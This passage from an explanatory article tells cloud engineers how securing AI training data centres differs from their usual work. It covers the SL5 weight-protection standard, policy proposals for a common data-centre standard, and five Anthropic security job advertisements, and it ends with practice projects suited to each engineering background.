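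Other SL5 requirements would be new to almost any cloud engineer. A physical device must limit how fast data can leave an enclave. Links between sites need two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Racks that process protected weights need shielding against radio emissions, and at least two authorised people must be present in a protected area at all times.

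The standard requires some hardware that didn't exist when it came out, such as accelerators that can block their host server's access to memory without relying on the host's processor. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators relied on that processor for part of this protection, and commercial chip makers generally didn't try to stop physical attacks. The standard therefore calls for developers to negotiate with chip makers while a chip is still in design. A cloud engineer who has only configured finished products would have to learn to write requirements for products that may be years away.

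The standard leaves several questions open. It gives no figure for the bandwidth limit, and its contributors were unsure whether anyone could secure a long-distance link well enough against a state. It lets a company certify its own buildings but doesn't settle whether such a certificate would mean much, or whether private background checks can ever be good enough. Thiergart said in her talk that US government clearances take too long for AI companies, which also employ many technical staff who aren't US citizens.

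The standard lists senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI as contributors, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. Their involvement suggests that large developers take level 5 seriously, but it doesn't show that any of them has reached it.

### Proposals for a common standard

Two policy organisations have argued that AI data centres need their own standard. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, draws on interviews with and advice from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It proposes a phased standard that starts with today's best practices and later adds protection against attacks by states.

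IAPS gives several reasons for acting early. Security is easier to design into a building than to add afterwards, and developers are building very quickly. A theft can also harm national security or a company's competitors as well as the company itself, so the company is likely to spend too little on prevention. With a common standard, governments could set conditions for contracts and exports, and companies could prove their security to insurers and customers.

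IAPS wanted NIST's Computer Security Division to write the standard with the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's July draft has one author from each, so part of the proposal is already under way. If the standard is phased, buyers may accept the first phase as good enough, but that phase wouldn't stop the states that worry IAPS most.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines where existing standards stop working. It compares the assumptions behind SP 800-53, ISO 27001, SOC 2 and several other standards with a data centre that trains leading models and has one owner and one tenant. ISO 27001 and SOC 2 are the certificates that customers most often request from cloud companies.

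The foundation concludes that many existing controls still apply and remain essential. Others depend on features that a training cluster lacks. For example, a standard may require inspection of internal traffic, but the interconnect has no place to put an inspection device. Existing standards also lack common terms for events such as weight theft or checkpoint tampering, which makes it harder to plan a response or compare incidents.

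Like NIST and the SL5 task force, the foundation favours overlays, but it recommends starting from NIST's high-impact baseline instead of the moderate one. The high-impact baseline makes sense for a cluster holding a developer's best model, but it may be excessive for a university or small company that rents 64 GPUs to adapt an open model.

The agreement on overlays helps engineers who already know SP 800-53. The catalogue will probably remain the shared reference, so the new material for them is the few dozen controls that a cluster changes. Engineers whose only audit experience is SOC 2 have more to learn, because those audits rarely cover firmware or chip suppliers.

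### A cloud customer becomes an operator

Five of Anthropic's job advertisements show how one AI developer divides this work. The *AI Platform Security Engineer* position, which no longer accepts applications, is closest to an ordinary cloud job. The role calls for access management, network segmentation, Kubernetes security and secure software release systems, and the advertisement doesn't mention firmware. The *Systems Integrity Security Architect* will design the startup process of bare-metal servers, from firmware to operating system. The *Engineering Manager, Hardware Platform Security* will lead a group that does similar work.

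The other two advertisements, both from Anthropic, share the title Data Center Security Engineer. One is for fleet management, where the engineer decides when machines may enter service, go for repair or be retired. The other is for storage, where the engineer is responsible for encryption, keys and disks.

| Role | Minimum experience | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|
| AI platform security | 5 to 15 or more years of software engineering | $300,000–405,000 |
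| Systems integrity | 8 years in systems security, 5 of them in firmware and hardware | $300,000–405,000 |
| Data centre security, fleet | 8 years managing or securing machines at the scale of a large cloud | $320,000–405,000 |
| Data centre security, storage | 10 years in storage device security | $405,000–485,000 |
| Hardware platform security manager | 10 years in systems security, 5 of them in firmware, hardware or operating systems, and 5 years managing people | $485,000–625,000 |

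The newer work exists because Anthropic is adding its own data centres, rented space in other companies' buildings and partner sites to the clouds it already uses. According to the manager's advertisement, the company is taking over duties that "cloud providers used to abstract away", including firmware integrity, boot verification, platform trust and host hardening. According to the fleet advertisement, the data centre security team is to supply the rest of Anthropic with machines that can prove they are in a trustworthy state, as a large cloud provider would have done.

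A repair shows how much work that involves. Suppose a technician has to replace a faulty network card. A cloud customer would notice only that one virtual server had stopped and another had started. If Anthropic's engineers built everything in the fleet advertisement, the repair might go like this:

1. Software cuts the server off from the network and opens a work order.
2. The work order unlocks the right area for the technician, and a sensor records that somebody has opened the server's case.
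3. The system compares the new card with the supplier's custody records.
4. The server restarts and has to pass attestation.
5. The fleet software lets the server back into service only if all the records agree.

When Anthropic wrote the advertisement, several of these steps still depended on people following a procedure. Anthropic wants software to enforce them, so that a machine can't return to service "on operator assertion alone". Many cloud engineers have done something similar by replacing a written rule about storage permissions with an automatic check that blocks violations. The method transfers well even for someone who has never handled a network card.

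The advertisement also asks for tools that are easy enough to use that people don't work around them. This is harder in a data centre than in a cloud account, because the people doing repairs may work for another company.

None of the five advertisements requires previous work on AI systems, though the systems integrity and manager roles list it as an advantage. Firmware experience is a much higher barrier, since employers ask for at least five years at or near that level for both of those roles. An engineer who has only used the cloud as a customer would struggle to meet that requirement, while someone who maintained servers inside Amazon, Google or Microsoft might already meet it.

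The advertised salary range is the same for the firmware architect and the cloud-focused engineer, so these jobs offer no extra pay for working closer to the hardware. An engineer who prefers identity or Kubernetes work has little financial reason to leave it.

All the hardware roles also require security that doesn't hinder other work. The architect must avoid slowing training, the manager's group must avoid slowing training or inference, and the storage engineer must not burden the people installing new equipment. The manager is also expected to judge new sites on evidence and accept limited risks instead of waiting for perfect protection. A candidate who can say how many GPU-hours a control uses has an advantage over one who can only list controls.

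These advertisements overlap only partly with the SL5 standard. Both strongly emphasize attestation, signed firmware and pressure on suppliers. But none of the five advertisements lists a security clearance or experience with radio shielding, and all five offer visa sponsorship. Anthropic may hire for those qualifications in other roles, or may not need them yet.

Job advertisements are also weak evidence about careers. They show whom a company hoped to attract, but not whom it hired or how well those people performed. Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification, so the years of experience it lists aren't firm minimums. Applicants can learn more by asking to speak to a team member who came from a cloud provider about which old habits caused trouble in the first few months.

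One developer's needs may also differ from those of a GPU cloud provider. Anthropic mostly has to protect its own models from outsiders and insiders, whereas a provider has to isolate customers from one another on shared equipment. Even so, an experienced cloud engineer who joined a provider with the ordinary faults that SemiAnalysis found could start working on them in the first week.

### Six backgrounds and a project for each

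| Background | Useful at once | Learn first | A small project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud identity | Short-lived credentials, narrow roles, access reviews | How Slurm and NFS identify users | Give each job on a small Slurm cluster its own certificate, then switch off the identity service during a run |
| Network | Default-deny rules, separate zones, tests from a tenant's side | RDMA, InfiniBand membership and management keys | Audit the partition keys on a test cluster and list what each server can reach |
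| Platform or Kubernetes | Admission rules, image scanning, automated configuration | GPU drivers, the container toolkit, synchronous jobs | Write a check that keeps jobs off servers with outdated GPU software |
| Detection | Log collection, alert tuning, investigations | Scheduler records, GPU measurements, what RDMA hides | Build an alert for a busy GPU with no assigned job, and count its false alarms |
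| Storage | Encryption, key management, expiry rules | Parallel file systems, checkpoint formats, disk destruction | Copy an encrypted checkpoint to three places, destroy its key, and show that no copy opens |
| Hyperscale hardware | Inventory, repairs, measured boot, BMCs | How one stopped server affects a job; GPU and DPU attestation | Build a gate that admits a server only if its startup measurements match an approved list |

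Most of these projects need little equipment. Slurm runs on a few ordinary virtual machines, and the attestation gate can use a virtual machine with a software version of the TPM chip. After building the gate, the engineer could update the machine's firmware and show how to update the approved list without locking out a healthy server. This is closer to the daily work than testing the gate with only one firmware version.

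Unlike the other projects, the network project needs real hardware because it uses InfiniBand. Two rented servers may be enough, but the engineer should get the provider's permission first. If the audit reveals other customers' machines, the engineer should stop and report it.

Engineers from five of the six backgrounds have probably never run a job in which every machine waits for the slowest. They can get this experience cheaply, because PyTorch can spread a tiny training job over several virtual machines without any GPUs. The engineer can pause one process for ten seconds and watch the others stop, then install a security agent on every machine and measure how much longer each step takes. A page of results from that test would show whether the candidate can protect a cluster without slowing it down, which employers repeatedly ask about in these advertisements.
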